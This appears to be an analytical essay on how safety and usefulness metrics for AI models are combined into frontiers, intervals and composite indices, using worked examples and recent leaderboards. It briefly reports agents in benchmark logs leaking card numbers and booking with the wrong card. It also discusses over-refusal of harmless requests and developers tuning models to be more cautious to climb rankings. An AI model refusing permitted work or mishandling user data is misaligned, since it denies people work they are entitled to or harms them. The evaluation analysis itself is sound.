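The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, plots frontiers of accuracy against cost. Its launch paper, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, scientific research and customer service, at a total cost of about $40,000. On average, fewer than a third of the models were on the frontier for a given benchmark, and the most expensive run was on the frontier for only one of the nine benchmarks. On a test of scientific data analysis, GPT-5 scored 30% and o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost. A buyer who saw only the accuracy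 ranking would have had no reason to consider o4-mini.

Kapoor and colleagues drew each frontier twice, once with cost in dollars and once with the number of tokens, the word fragments that models process and generate. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the dollar frontier for one of the eight benchmarks it was run on, and on the token frontier for three. Dollars matter more to a buyer, but prices change. The price of OpenAI's o3 had fallen by 80% since its release, and a drop that large can move a model onto the dollar frontier even if the model hasn't changed.

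Neither version had an axis for harm. On the web benchmarks, an agent that declines to answer scores zero, and so does one that leaks a user's credit card number while failing the task. The researchers searched the agents' logs and found errors such as flights booked with the wrong card. An agent could therefore look efficient on the chart and still be unfit for use.

Plotting each safety and capability metric on its own chart can also hide a trade-off. In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied methods that shorten models' reasoning to save money. They plotted each method's score against the length of its reasoning on four tests. With Qwen3-8B, a training method called L1 was on the frontier for multilingual knowledge and for admitting that a question has no answer in the supplied text, but off it on both tests of harmful requests. One L1 version gained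 2.3 points on the multilingual test while its rate of safe responses to harmful prompts fell from 68.8% to 58.8%. A developer that published only the first two charts would have reported the improvement without showing the drop in safety.

Kapoor and colleagues also joined their frontier points with straight lines to form a convex hull, a shape that bulges outwards. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) had earlier justified this on the grounds that a user can obtain any weighted average of two agents' accuracy and cost by choosing between them at random.

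In the invented example, sending half of all requests to B and half to C would refuse 93% of harmful requests and complete 87% of harmless tasks. That mixture dominates E, which scores 93% and 86%, so E is on the frontier but inside the hull. It is less clear whether the developer should discard E. Averaging works well for costs, because a bill is a sum, but badly against a determined attacker, who can resubmit a request until it reaches the more permissive setting. A safety report should therefore plot the settings as separate points, and draw lines between them only if the developer would run the mixture and has tested it against repeated attempts.

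### More metrics, fewer exclusions

With more metrics, an option has more chances to beat each of its rivals on something. The effect is easy to calculate when scores are unrelated and there are no ties. Rank 50 models by their first metric, from best to worst. The model in position k is on the frontier if it has the best second score among the first k models, which happens with probability 1/k. The expected number on the frontier is therefore

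1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/50 ≈ 4.5.

By a similar argument, adding a third metric raises the expected number of undominated models to 10.9. With five metrics, it is about 28, which is more than half the models.

Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, calculated how many metrics it takes before almost no option is dominated. The number is about 2.9 times the natural logarithm of the number of options, or roughly 11 metrics for 50 models. A rough check gives the same answer. The chance that one given model beats another on all 11 metrics is 1 in 2,048, and 50 models form 2,450 ordered pairs, so only about one model should be dominated.

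Real metrics are related, which changes how many models are on the frontier. If the metrics all rise with general capability, as many benchmarks do, the best models will dominate more of the field. If two metrics trade off perfectly, every model is on the frontier. System cards report dozens of measures, so a developer that wants its model on the frontier can usually find one more measure on which the model wins. If D answered faster than B, adding a column for speed would put D back on the frontier.

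That column might be legitimate, since speed matters to users. But the developer should choose the metrics before seeing the results and explain why each one belongs. It also helps to show the frontier for the two or three metrics that matter most to the decision and put the rest in a table, because a claim to be undominated on 11 metrics conveys almost no information.

### Measuring a frontier by its area

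Researchers who compare whole frontiers often reduce each one to a single number, the hypervolume. They pick a reference point that represents poor performance, then measure the region of scores that are better than the reference point and that at least one option matches or beats. With two metrics, the hypervolume is an area, and a larger area is supposed to mean a better set of options.

For the invented example, take 80% refusals and 60% completed tasks as the reference point. Cutting the region into vertical strips, from C through E and B to A, gives

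(10 × 30) + (3 × 26) + (3 × 24) + (3 × 10) = 480.

With (90, 70) as the reference point, the area falls to

(3 × 16) + (3 × 14) = 90.

Moving the reference point has changed which settings count. A and C now contribute nothing to the area, because A completes exactly 70% of tasks and C refuses exactly 90% of harmful requests, which puts both on the edge of the region. The fall in the total is harmless in itself, since every frontier measured from the new point will have a smaller area.

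The choice of reference point can also change which of two developers scores higher. If one company offers settings A and C and another offers B and E, the first leads by 8,730 to 8,250 when the reference point is (0, 0), a seemingly neutral choice for percentages, but trails by 390 to 410 when it is (80, 60). Li and Yao give a similar example, in which one set leads by 44 to 40 but trails by 48 to 49 after the reference point moves slightly.

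A common convention makes the choice of reference point less arbitrary. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) places the point beyond the worst frontier score on each metric by a tenth of the range between the worst and best scores. In the example, that gives a reference point of (89.1, 68) and an area of about 128, and A and C contribute to the area again. But the range depends on which settings are compared, so two reports that apply the rule separately will get different reference points and areas that can't be compared.

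Hypervolume can help engineers track progress on one system against a fixed reference point, but it is a poor summary for a reader deciding whether to use a model. A company can score higher by offering a wider choice of settings, though the reader will use only one. Choosing the reference point also involves judging which scores are too low to matter. A report that gives the hypervolume should also give the reference point, the reason for choosing it, and the result with at least one other reference point.

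### Is B really better than D?

So far we have treated the percentages for settings A to E as exact. A real test estimates them from a limited number of prompts, and another sample of similar prompts would give slightly different results. A confidence interval expresses that uncertainty. If testers repeated the procedure many times, about 95% of their 95% confidence intervals would contain the true value.

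Suppose the developer tested each setting on 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, drawn independently for each setting. An approximate 95% interval for the difference between two rates is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n].

B leads D by 2 percentage points (±2.7) on refusals and by 4 points (±4.8) on completed tasks. Both intervals include zero, so the test has not shown that B is better on either metric, and dominance requires it to be better on both. Even if the measured rates were exactly right, B would beat D on both metrics in only about 88% of repeat tests. The developer may reasonably prefer B, but the results so far establish its dominance over D only in this sample, not for the settings in general.

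How many prompts would settle the question? Testers usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a gap of a stated size if it exists. The number needed for each setting is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

This gives about 1,860 harmful prompts per setting for the 2-point gap in refusals, and about 1,440 harmless prompts for the 4-point gap in tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting both gaps, and so of establishing dominance, the developer would need about 2,200 prompts of each kind. Halving a gap roughly quadruples the number required, which is a serious obstacle for agent benchmarks with only a few dozen tasks that are expensive to run.

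*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends reporting intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, and the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%. Another model with 87 correct answers may be no better.

The usual formula for a confidence interval fails when the observed rate is zero, so very low rates need a different one. Al Hasan and Biswas report Falcon's harmful compliance on OR-Bench as 0.00% ± 0.00, but 655 harmful prompts cannot prove that it never gives a harmful answer. The Wilson interval, which keeps some width even at zero, runs from 0% to about 0.6%. For Qwen-2.5-7B, whose 0.16% amounts to about one harmful answer, it runs from 0.03% to 0.9%. If Qwen had avoided that answer, it would have dominated Falcon, and Falcon would not be on the five-model frontier. Wilson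 intervals are a sensible default for any report on these metrics. *ShallowDefend* (2026), a paper on defending models against harmful multi-turn conversations, reports them for both its safety rates and its over-refusal rates.

### Same prompts, repeated runs

The calculation for B and D assumed that each setting was tested on different prompts. Testers can usually get a more precise comparison by giving both settings the same prompts. Some requests are harder to refuse than others, and a paired comparison removes much of that variation by using only the prompts on which the settings disagree.

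Suppose B and D both receive the same 500 harmful prompts, and B refuses 480 while D refuses 470. In one case, B refuses 12 prompts that D answers, and D refuses 2 that B answers. B's lead is 2 percentage points with a margin of error of about 1.5, and chance alone would rarely produce such a lopsided split. In another case, the disagreements are 25 and 15. The lead is still 2 points, but the margin of error is about 2.5, so the result is inconclusive. Because the refusal rates are the same in both cases, readers can tell them apart only if the report gives the number of disagreements in each direction or releases the results for each prompt.

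The usual procedure is McNemar's test, which treats each disagreement as a fair coin toss. If all m disagreements favour the same side, the probability of a result at least that one-sided is 2 × (1/2)ᵐ. This is below 5% only when m is at least six, so with n prompts, a gap smaller than 6/n cannot be statistically significant at the 5% level.

Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, applied this test to the logs of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. On a software-repair benchmark with 48 shared tasks, the smallest gap that could pass was 12.5 percentage points. In practice, each agent solves some tasks that the other fails, so they estimated that 80% power would require a true gap of 20.7 points. The top run cost $170.78 and solved seven more tasks (14.6 points) than a run costing $34.16, but the test could not distinguish the two.

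Across seven benchmarks, 27 of the 35 steps up in cost along the frontiers brought no detectable gain in accuracy. Only one benchmark, a set of 307 programming problems, showed a detectable gain at all four of its steps. These results do not show that the cheaper agents were as good. On the software benchmark, only 4.8% of pairs of agents had intervals narrow enough to rule out a difference of more than 10 points. For more than a third of the pairs, the data established neither a difference nor a practical tie.

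Another source of error is that a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. Repeated runs show how much its behaviour varies. *AI Agents That Matter* ran each agent five times on 164 programming problems and reported both the range of results and an interval. Most evaluations omit repeat runs because of the expense. In the leaderboard logs, Srinivasan and Menzies found only four configurations with repeat runs.

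But ten attempts at one request provide less information than one attempt at each of ten requests. In Anthropic's Claude Code test of Sonnet 5, the 610 attempts in each set came from 61 requests. If all 610 were independent, the fall of 15.8 points in harmful help would have a margin of about 4 points, and the rise of 5.8 points in failures on permitted work a margin of about 2.6. If each request gave the same outcome every time, there would be only 61 independent results in each set, and the margins would be about 12.5 and 8.1 points. The fall in harmful help is larger than its margin even in this worst case, but the rise in failures is not, so it might be noise. The true margins lie between these extremes, and a paired analysis could reduce them if both models faced the same requests.

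The same caution applies to benchmarks that include several rewordings of one request. Analysts can handle both problems by treating each original request, with all its attempts and variants, as a single unit when they calculate an interval.

### Many comparisons at once

Five settings form ten pairs, so comparing every pair on two metrics takes 20 comparisons. If the settings were identical and each comparison used the usual 5% significance level, about one of the 20 would show a significant difference by chance. Thirty identical settings would require 870 comparisons and produce more than 40 false alarms on average.

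One remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each of the 20 must meet a standard of 0.25%. This makes even one false alarm unlikely, but it misses many real differences. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient. It sorts the results from strongest to weakest evidence and sets a less demanding standard for each successive one, to keep false alarms to about 5% of the differences it accepts. In Srinivasan and Menzies's software benchmark, 37% of pairs were indistinguishable without any correction, 40% with Benjamini–Hochberg and 63% with Bonferroni. Because the method affects how many differences a report can claim, the developer should choose it in advance.

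A correction does not fix the frontier, which tends to include settings that scored well by luck. A setting that is tested on easy prompts by chance moves outwards and pushes its unlucky neighbours off the frontier. If 50 copies of one model were each tested on their own random prompts, about 4.5 of them would be undominated, for the same reason as with 50 models whose scores are unrelated. A developer who has picked a setting from the frontier of a large search should test it again on fresh prompts and publish the second result, which will often be a little worse.

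Shan and colleagues propose a more ambitious algorithm for websites where people vote between two anonymous answers. It estimates how often each model would beat a random opponent on each metric. Once it has enough evidence about a model, it classifies that model as on or off the frontier and collects further votes only to assess undecided models. Under the paper's statistical assumptions, the finished frontier is entirely correct with a probability chosen in advance, such as 95%. A safety tester could apply the same idea by running more prompts on B and D, which are hard to separate, and fewer on A and C. However, the algorithm is not guaranteed to finish when models are exactly tied, and ties are common among models that almost never give harmful answers.

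### Drawing the uncertainty

Most frontier charts show dots joined by a crisp line. The simplest improvement is to give each dot horizontal and vertical error bars, as *AI Agents That Matter* did for accuracy and cost. With 500 prompts per metric, B's bars would extend about 1.7 points either side for refusals and 3.2 for tasks. D's bars would be slightly longer, and the two sets would overlap.

Two settings can differ even when their bars overlap. In the paired case with 12 disagreements against 2, the separate bars for B and D would overlap although the difference between them is clear. The report should therefore also give an interval for any difference it relies on. If each bar of a cross covers 95%, the box they form covers only about 90%, because either score can fall outside its bar.

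Researchers use the bootstrap to estimate how uncertain a frontier is, because error bars on the individual points don't show this. They draw a new sample of the same size from the prompts they tested, allowing repeats, then recalculate the frontier, and repeat this thousands of times. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026), which compares ways to stop a model from reasoning for too long, uses 10,000 such samples for its intervals and draws uncertainty bands around its frontiers. The bands are pointwise, meaning they give the uncertainty at each position on the curve separately, so the whole curve is less likely to lie inside the band than any single point on it.

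The bootstrap can also show how often each option is on the frontier. When Zeng and colleagues resampled their prompts, the methods on the original frontiers usually stayed there. But the exact set of methods on the frontier for harmful requests recurred in only 30.8% of samples, because others near the frontier often joined it. A column showing the percentage of samples in which each option is on the frontier would be more useful than a "yes" or "no", particularly for a setting like D, which a slightly different set of prompts could put back on the frontier.

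Error bars cover only sampling error. Srinivasan and Menzies recalculated the costs on the agent leaderboard and found one run listed at $489.29 that should have been about $41.76, apparently because the accounting had counted stored text twice. Error bars would not have revealed that mistake. Similarly, a judge that misclassifies harmful answers can shift every point on a safety chart in the same direction, however many prompts the testers use. A developer can show the effect by drawing the frontier separately for two judges and marking the settings that stay on it under both.

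## What happens when the metrics are folded into one score?

In the invented example, settings A, B, C and E are all on the frontier, but a customer can use only one at a time. A composite score, one number computed from several metrics, makes the choice. The usual formula is a weighted average:

score = w × (harmful requests refused) + (1 − w) × (harmless tasks completed).

The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much safety counts in the score. At w = 0.5, a percentage point of refusals counts as much as a percentage point of completed tasks, so B (96% refused, 84% completed) and C (90% and 90%) tie at 90. B scores higher than C only when w is above 0.5. When w is above about 0.82, A (99% and 70%) scores highest.

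E (93% refusals and 86% completed tasks) cannot get the highest score at any weight, because it lies inside the convex hull. Yet a customer who needed at least 92% refusals and 85% completed tasks could use only E. The formula therefore excludes some reasonable preferences, whatever the weights. Whoever designs the score must also decide which metrics to include and how to put them on a common scale.

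### Choosing the metrics

Leaving a metric out gives it a weight of zero, and including two versions of the same metric counts it twice. Suppose the developer added a second test of harmless tasks, and every setting scored the same on it as on the first. An equal average of the three metrics would give safety a weight of one-third, and C would beat B by 90 to 88, although the new test had added no information.

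The same problem arises when someone shortens a long list of tests. BIG-bench, a suite of more than 200 tasks for language models, has a "lite" version with 24. *Metritocracy* (Procaccia, Schiffer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule for checking whether such a subset represents the full list. If a model ranks first on 23 of 100 metrics and the analyst chooses a group size of 10, the model must also rank first on at least two of the metrics kept. A similar condition applies to the top two places, the top three and so on.

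This rule would stop a developer from dropping every test on which a rival does well. But it doesn't correct an imbalance in the original list, so if 90 of 100 tests measured capability, a representative subset could have the same imbalance. Procaccia and colleagues also offer a version in which the analyst names groups of metrics that the subset must represent. That version would suit a report that has to cover both safety and capability.

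### How rescaling changes the weights

Metrics often come in different units, such as percentages, seconds and dollars, so analysts normalise them, or rescale them to a common range, before averaging. One common method gives the worst observed score a 0 and the best a 1:

rescaled score = (score − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest).

Across settings A to E, refusal rates range from 90% to 99% and task completion rates from 70% to 90%. Rescaling each metric so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1 gives B 0.67 for refusals and 0.70 for tasks, while C gets 0 and 1. With equal weights, B then averages 0.68 and C averages 0.50, although their raw averages are equal.

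Suppose the developer adds a poor setting, F, which refuses only 60% of harmful requests and completes 92% of harmless tasks. F widens the range of refusal rates from 9 percentage points to 39. C's rescaled score for refusals rises from 0 to 0.77, while B's rises only from 0.67 to 0.92. C's overall score is now higher than B's, 0.84 to 0.78, though neither setting has changed.

The wider a metric's range, the less each point on it counts. Equal weights on the rescaled scores are therefore unequal weights on the raw ones. Without F, the effective weight on refusals is

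(1/9) ÷ (1/9 + 1/20) ≈ 0.69,

and with F it is

(1/39) ÷ (1/39 + 1/22) ≈ 0.36.

B beats C only if this weight is above 0.5. Adding F to the comparison reduced the value of one point of refusals from 2.2 points of completed tasks to less than 0.6. Dividing each metric by its standard deviation, another common method, gives almost the same two weights. A developer who wanted C to win could include F and still say truthfully that safety and usefulness had equal weights.

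The remedy is to fix the range in advance. The testing firm Artificial Analysis does this for AA-Briefcase, a test of office work that counts toward its composite capability score, the Intelligence Index. AA-Briefcase produces Elo ratings, which come from head-to-head comparisons. The firm subtracts 500 from each rating, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. It also freezes each model's rating when the model joins the index, so later models cannot change it. The choice of 2,000 is still a judgement about how much the test should count. At the current 15% weight, a lead of 100 Elo points adds 0.75 points to the index, but it would add 1.5 if the firm divided by 1,000.

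Another option is to compare every model with a fixed reference. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* grades safety relative to a reference model built from two existing systems. A model with a good grade compares well with those two systems but may still not be safe enough for a given use. Refusal and completion rates need neither remedy because they are already percentages with a natural zero.

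### Which formulas limit compensation?

In a weighted average, a high score on one metric can make up for a low score on another. This is compensation, and it can go a long way. With equal weights on raw scores, a model that refused every request would score 50, and F would score 76 despite failing to refuse 40% of harmful requests. Other formulas are stricter:

| Setting | Harmful requests refused | Harmless tasks completed | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
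|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 70% | 84.5 | 83.2 | 70 |
| B | 96% | 84% | 90.0 | 89.8 | 84 |
| C | 90% | 90% | 90.0 | 90.0 | 90 |
| F | 60% | 92% | 76.0 | 74.3 | 60 |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 50.0 | 0.0 | 0 |

The geometric mean multiplies the two scores and takes the square root, so a zero on either metric gives a total of zero. How much a gain on one metric offsets a loss on the other also changes as the scores become unbalanced. An extra point of refusals makes up for losing about 1.5 points of completed tasks for F, which refuses too little, but only 0.7 for A. The minimum takes the lower of the two scores, so a higher score on the other metric can't make up for it. A would score 70 whether it refused 75% of harmful requests or 99%, so most of what the developer measured doesn't affect the total.

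The harmonic mean, 2xy ÷ (x + y), is slightly stricter than the geometric mean. HiveTrace uses it in a leaderboard for the filters that screen requests and answers. It first combines the share of harmful content caught and the share of safe content passed within each dataset, and then combines the scores across datasets. The order matters because a filter that blocks everything in one dataset and nothing in another gets zero on both. If the shares were averaged across the two datasets first, the same filter would catch 50% of harmful content and pass 50% of safe content, which gives a harmonic mean of 50%.

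Formulas such as the geometric mean penalize very low scores, but most of the debate about safety is over scores near 100%. If a model's refusal rate on harmful requests falls from 99% to 98%, it carries out twice as many of them, yet the geometric mean drops by only about 0.5%.

Taking the geometric mean of failure rates instead of success rates, with lower being better, creates a worse problem. The geometric mean of A's failure rates (1% and 30%) is about 5.5%, compared with 8% for B and 10% for C, so A would rank first where C had before. A model that refused everything would have failure rates of 0% and 100%, and so a perfect score of zero. The arithmetic mean ranks settings the same way whether a developer uses failure rates or success rates. With a geometric or harmonic mean, the developer should convert failure rates to success rates first, as HiveTrace does.

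Some designers average ranks, which avoids rescaling but discards the size of every gap. When only frontier settings are ranked on two metrics, with no ties, they all have the same average rank because their order on one metric is the reverse of their order on the other. A, B, C and E each average 2.5. Adding D, which B dominates, leaves B at 2.5 and moves the others to 3, so B wins only because the ranking includes a setting that nobody should use.

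A different approach is to give no credit after a serious failure. In AutomationBench-AA, another part of the Intelligence Index, an agent completes tasks in simulated business software without breaking set conditions, called guardrails. It earns partial credit for each objective it completes, but breaking any guardrail reduces its score for that task to zero. Good results elsewhere can still offset these failures, because Artificial Analysis averages the scores from all 657 tasks and gives the test a weight of 5% in the index. An agent that broke a guardrail on every task could lose no more than 5 of the index's 100 points.

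### A safety index that favours refusal

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 2026) introduced the Safety Index, a composite of the two rates at issue here. The index combines five evaluations. Four are the firm's versions of the public tests FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench. The fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, is the firm's own test of whether refusals hold up when a user tries common tricks to get round them.

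The index pairs harmful requests with harmless ones about the same type of harm, then takes a "refusal-weighted mean" of the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless ones answered. Artificial Analysis says it counts harmless requests because otherwise a model that refused everything would rank first. It says it gives refusals more weight because the index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use.

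The second reason supports a weight above 0.5 on refusals, but "refusal-weighted" could describe either 0.6 or 0.85. With an ordinary weighted average, B scores higher than C at both weights. But the best of the five settings is B at 0.6 and A at 0.85, even though A fails 30% of harmless tasks. A model that refused everything would score 60 at a weight of 0.6 and 85 at 0.85, whereas with a weighted harmonic mean it would score zero at either weight. Readers therefore need both the weight and the formula to know how heavily the index penalizes over-refusal.

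Covering only condemned harms makes the extra weight easier to defend, but it also limits what a buyer can learn from the index. Artificial Analysis left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the right response to them is a matter of judgement, and data privacy because it depends heavily on context. It intends to cover these areas in a future release. Until then, a fall in accuracy on questions about social bias, such as the one Anthropic reported for Sonnet 5, would not affect a model's score. The index measures how well models distinguish harmful from harmless requests in a few areas, which is narrower than the name "Safety Index" suggests.

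The index's selection of harms draws on a risk taxonomy that NVIDIA and Microsoft developed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026). NVIDIA also releases open-weight models, and the index compares such models with proprietary ones. That doesn't make the taxonomy wrong, but it gives readers a reason to ask who chose the metrics as well as the weights.

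The index also compares models tested under different conditions. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, where filters may be running, and open-weight models locally with no separate safety filter. It does so to simulate what a motivated attacker could use. The index may therefore understate the refusal rate for a company that plans to run an open-weight model behind its own filter.

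Publishers can use the same kind of data without combining it. Scale AI's own FORTRESS leaderboard shows a risk score and an over-refusal score side by side and ranks models by risk, so readers can see whether a model reached its position partly by refusing harmless requests. In *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, the Center for AI Safety describes its dashboard, which averages six tests of high-risk behaviour into a Risk Index and ranks performance on text and vision separately. This prevents a gain in capability from offsetting a rise in risk, although a good result on one risk test can still offset a bad result on another.

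### A change of tests, and a lost lead

A composite score can change even when the models do not. On 4 September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.2 of its Intelligence Index, which ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second. Later that month, it released version 4.3, in which the two models tied at 53.

The new version kept each category's weight but replaced two tests that together made up 15% of the index. Terminal-Bench 4.0, a harder version of a command-line test, replaced version 2.1, and AutomationBench-AA replaced 𝜏³-Banking. Astra scored 59.1% on the new Terminal-Bench and Fable 52.0%, a gap worth 0.7 points on the index. Astra also did better on AutomationBench-AA, while Fable did better on AA-Briefcase and on SciCode, a test of scientific programming.

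The revision also widened the lead of OpenAI's Astra over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 4 points in version 4.2 to 6 in version 4.3. Astra's lead of 19.2 percentage points on the new Terminal-Bench accounts for 1.9 of those 6 points.

Artificial Analysis had sensible reasons for the changes. It wanted harder, more realistic tasks and more tests with private questions or answers, which developers cannot train on. Keeping the old tests would not have kept the index constant either. When the best models score too close to the maximum for a test to separate them, the test is saturated. It keeps its official weight but hardly affects the ranking, so the remaining tests count for more. The firm had dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, in version 4.2 because it was saturated.

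Its version history shows how much the official weights moved in 2026:

| Version | Agents, later "knowledge work" | Coding | Science | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0, January | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 4.1, June | 34% | 24% | 24% | 18% |
| 4.2 and 4.3, September | 30% | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| 5.0, October | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The categories changed too. GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning about long documents, counted for 10% under "general" in September and 5% under "knowledge work" in October. Each scheme is defensible, so a one-point lead that depends on which one was in force is weak evidence that one model is better than another. A comparison over time is valid only if the publisher recalculates the older models' scores under the new version.

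The tie at 53 also left out a large difference in cost. Artificial Analysis put the average cost per task at $3.26 for Astra and $7.63 for Fable, and it published a cost frontier next to the ranking so readers could see the difference.

Although the index measures capability, it contains a small trade-off between knowledge and honesty. Two of its components come from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Accuracy has a weight of 10%, and avoiding hallucination has a weight of 5%, where hallucination means giving a wrong answer instead of admitting ignorance. A model could therefore gain 10 points of accuracy, raise its hallucination rate by 20 points and keep the same overall score. For a medical adviser, that weighting might favor accuracy far too much.

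### Metrics as voters

Could a better formula avoid these problems? Economists studied a similar question for elections. In 1950 Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, apply the theorem to AI benchmarks by treating each metric as a voter that ranks the models. With at least two metrics and at least three models, no rule for turning the metrics' rankings into an overall ranking can satisfy all of these conditions:

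- The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- It always gives a complete and consistent ranking, so that if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- If every metric ranks X above Y, the overall ranking does too.
- The overall order of X and Y depends only on how each metric orders those two, whatever other models are in the comparison.
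- No single metric always decides the result.

Settings A, B and D show that the difficulty arises even with two metrics. Under a majority vote, A ties with both B and D because each setting wins on one metric in either comparison. A consistent ranking would then have to tie B with D, but B beats D on both metrics.

With three metrics, a majority vote can go round in a circle. Gordienko and colleagues found this example in results on formal logic from HELM, a public evaluation project:

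| Place | Accuracy | Speed | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Second | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Third | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on speed and brevity. Whichever model a report ranks first, another model beats it on two of the three metrics.

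Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. Because they searched through many sets of three metrics, this result shows that someone who looks for a cycle can nearly always find one, but not that a typical choice of metrics produces one.

Average rank never produces a cycle, but it breaks the fourth condition. In the world history results, Claude 3 Opus ranked third of 15 models, ahead of Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. The researchers then added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15. Llama 2 was faster than Claude but slower than GPT-3.5, so it lowered Claude's speed rank by one place and left GPT-3.5's unchanged. Claude fell to fifth overall, behind both Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Adding one model reversed the order of two others in 44 of the 57 subjects.

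Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only the order of the models. It doesn't cover a weighted average of raw scores, which also uses the size of the gaps. Such an average cannot produce a cycle, and adding a new model cannot reverse the order of two existing ones. However, it requires a fixed exchange rate between the metrics, and people dispute that rate when no threshold is agreed. Rescaling to the observed range removes the second guarantee, since adding F could then reverse the order of B and C.

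Zhang and Hardt (2024), discussed by Gordienko and colleagues, used Arrow's theorem to argue that benchmarks face a trade-off between diversity and stability. Tests that rank models differently provide more information, but they make the combined ranking more sensitive to irrelevant changes, such as adding a weak model. If all the tests agreed, almost any formula would give the same order. A report on safety and usefulness combines metrics because they may disagree, so its overall ranking is likely to be least stable when safety and usefulness conflict most.

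The impossibility disappears if the metrics' rankings follow certain patterns. One is single-peakedness, which means the models can be arranged in a line so that each metric ranks one model highest and ranks the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. Majority voting then gives a consistent ranking. Gordienko and colleagues proved similar results for two other patterns, one based on dividing the models into groups and the other on limiting how much the rankings differ. They tested single-peakedness on 3,486 combinations of models and metrics from HELM. In 1,426 of these (41%), it held for all 57 subjects. The metrics covered accuracy and efficiency, so the figure may differ for safety tests.

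Majority voting among the metrics avoids the inconsistency if each metric is single-peaked, meaning that it gets steadily worse in either direction from its best setting. This may hold when a developer varies a single control from strict to permissive, as in settings A, B, E and C. Refusals are best at A and get steadily worse towards C, while completed tasks do the reverse. A third metric, such as user satisfaction, would fit the pattern if it had one peak along the line. However, if the metrics are ordered by where they peak, the winner is the setting where the middle one peaks, so the outcome still depends on which metrics are included. With three capability metrics and two safety metrics, the vote will tend to favour a more permissive setting than with the numbers reversed.

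### The case for a single score

Despite these problems, many buyers need some way to shortlist models. The Safety Index covers dozens of models, and few customers can compare them all on five tests. A frontier won't help much if there are many metrics, since almost every model will be on it. Artificial Analysis describes its Intelligence Index as a useful synthesis that has limitations and may not suit every purpose, which is a reasonable way to describe a shortlisting tool.

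An index also makes it harder for developers to promote only the metrics that favor them, provided an outside tester applies the same metrics and weights to everyone and sets them before seeing the results. In September 2026, OpenAI could have advertised Astra's lead on Terminal-Bench, and Anthropic could have advertised Fable's on AA-Briefcase. Both claims would have been true, but a buyer could not have combined them into an overall comparison.

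Developers can still tune their models to raise their index scores. Artificial Analysis raised the weight of tests with private questions or answers from 20% to 45% over the two September revisions, which makes it harder to train a model on the answers. But a private test doesn't stop a developer from making a model more cautious in general. If a weighted average gave refusals a weight of 0.85 and harmless answers 0.15, one extra point of refusals would make up for losing almost six points of harmless answers, and a developer might well accept that to move up a public ranking.

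Publishing the two rates next to the total would expose such a move and let buyers who disagree with the weights calculate their own ranking.

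## Who should choose the weights, and can a report avoid choosing?

A buyer who recalculates a ranking has to pick a weight, and the number is easy to misread. When refusals have a weight of w and completed tasks have the rest, one percentage point of refusals is worth

w ÷ (1 − w)

points of completed tasks. That is 1 point at w = 0.5 and 4 points at w = 0.8. A buyer who sets w at 0.8 would therefore give up as many as four points of completed tasks to gain one point of refusals. The weight is an exchange rate, and a sensible rate depends on how much damage a harmful answer does compared with a blocked task, and on how common harmful requests are.

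People more often start from a statement about importance, such as "safety matters four times as much as usefulness". That doesn't set an exchange rate, because it doesn't say how much safety is being compared with how much usefulness. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), a supplement to the UK Treasury's manual for appraising policies, warns against deriving weights from importance alone. It gives the example of a family buying a car. Safety is very important to them, but if all the cars are about equally safe, it should get a low weight because it hardly helps them choose. The method scores the worst option on each criterion 0 and the best 100, so if safety had a high weight, a trivial difference in it could decide the purchase.

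### Swing weighting

The guidance recommends swing weighting, which asks people to value specific improvements. For settings A to E, the person choosing the weights starts with an imaginary setting that has the worst result on both metrics, refusing 90% of harmful requests and completing 70% of harmless tasks. They then decide whether they would rather raise refusals from 90% to 99% or completed tasks from 70% to 90%. If they choose refusals, that improvement gets a score of 100. They score the other in proportion, so if they think the gain in completed tasks is worth 60% as much, it gets 60.

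Dividing each score by the total gives weights of 0.625 and 0.375 on the rescaled metrics. The exchange rate is

(100 ÷ 9) ÷ (60 ÷ 20) ≈ 3.7

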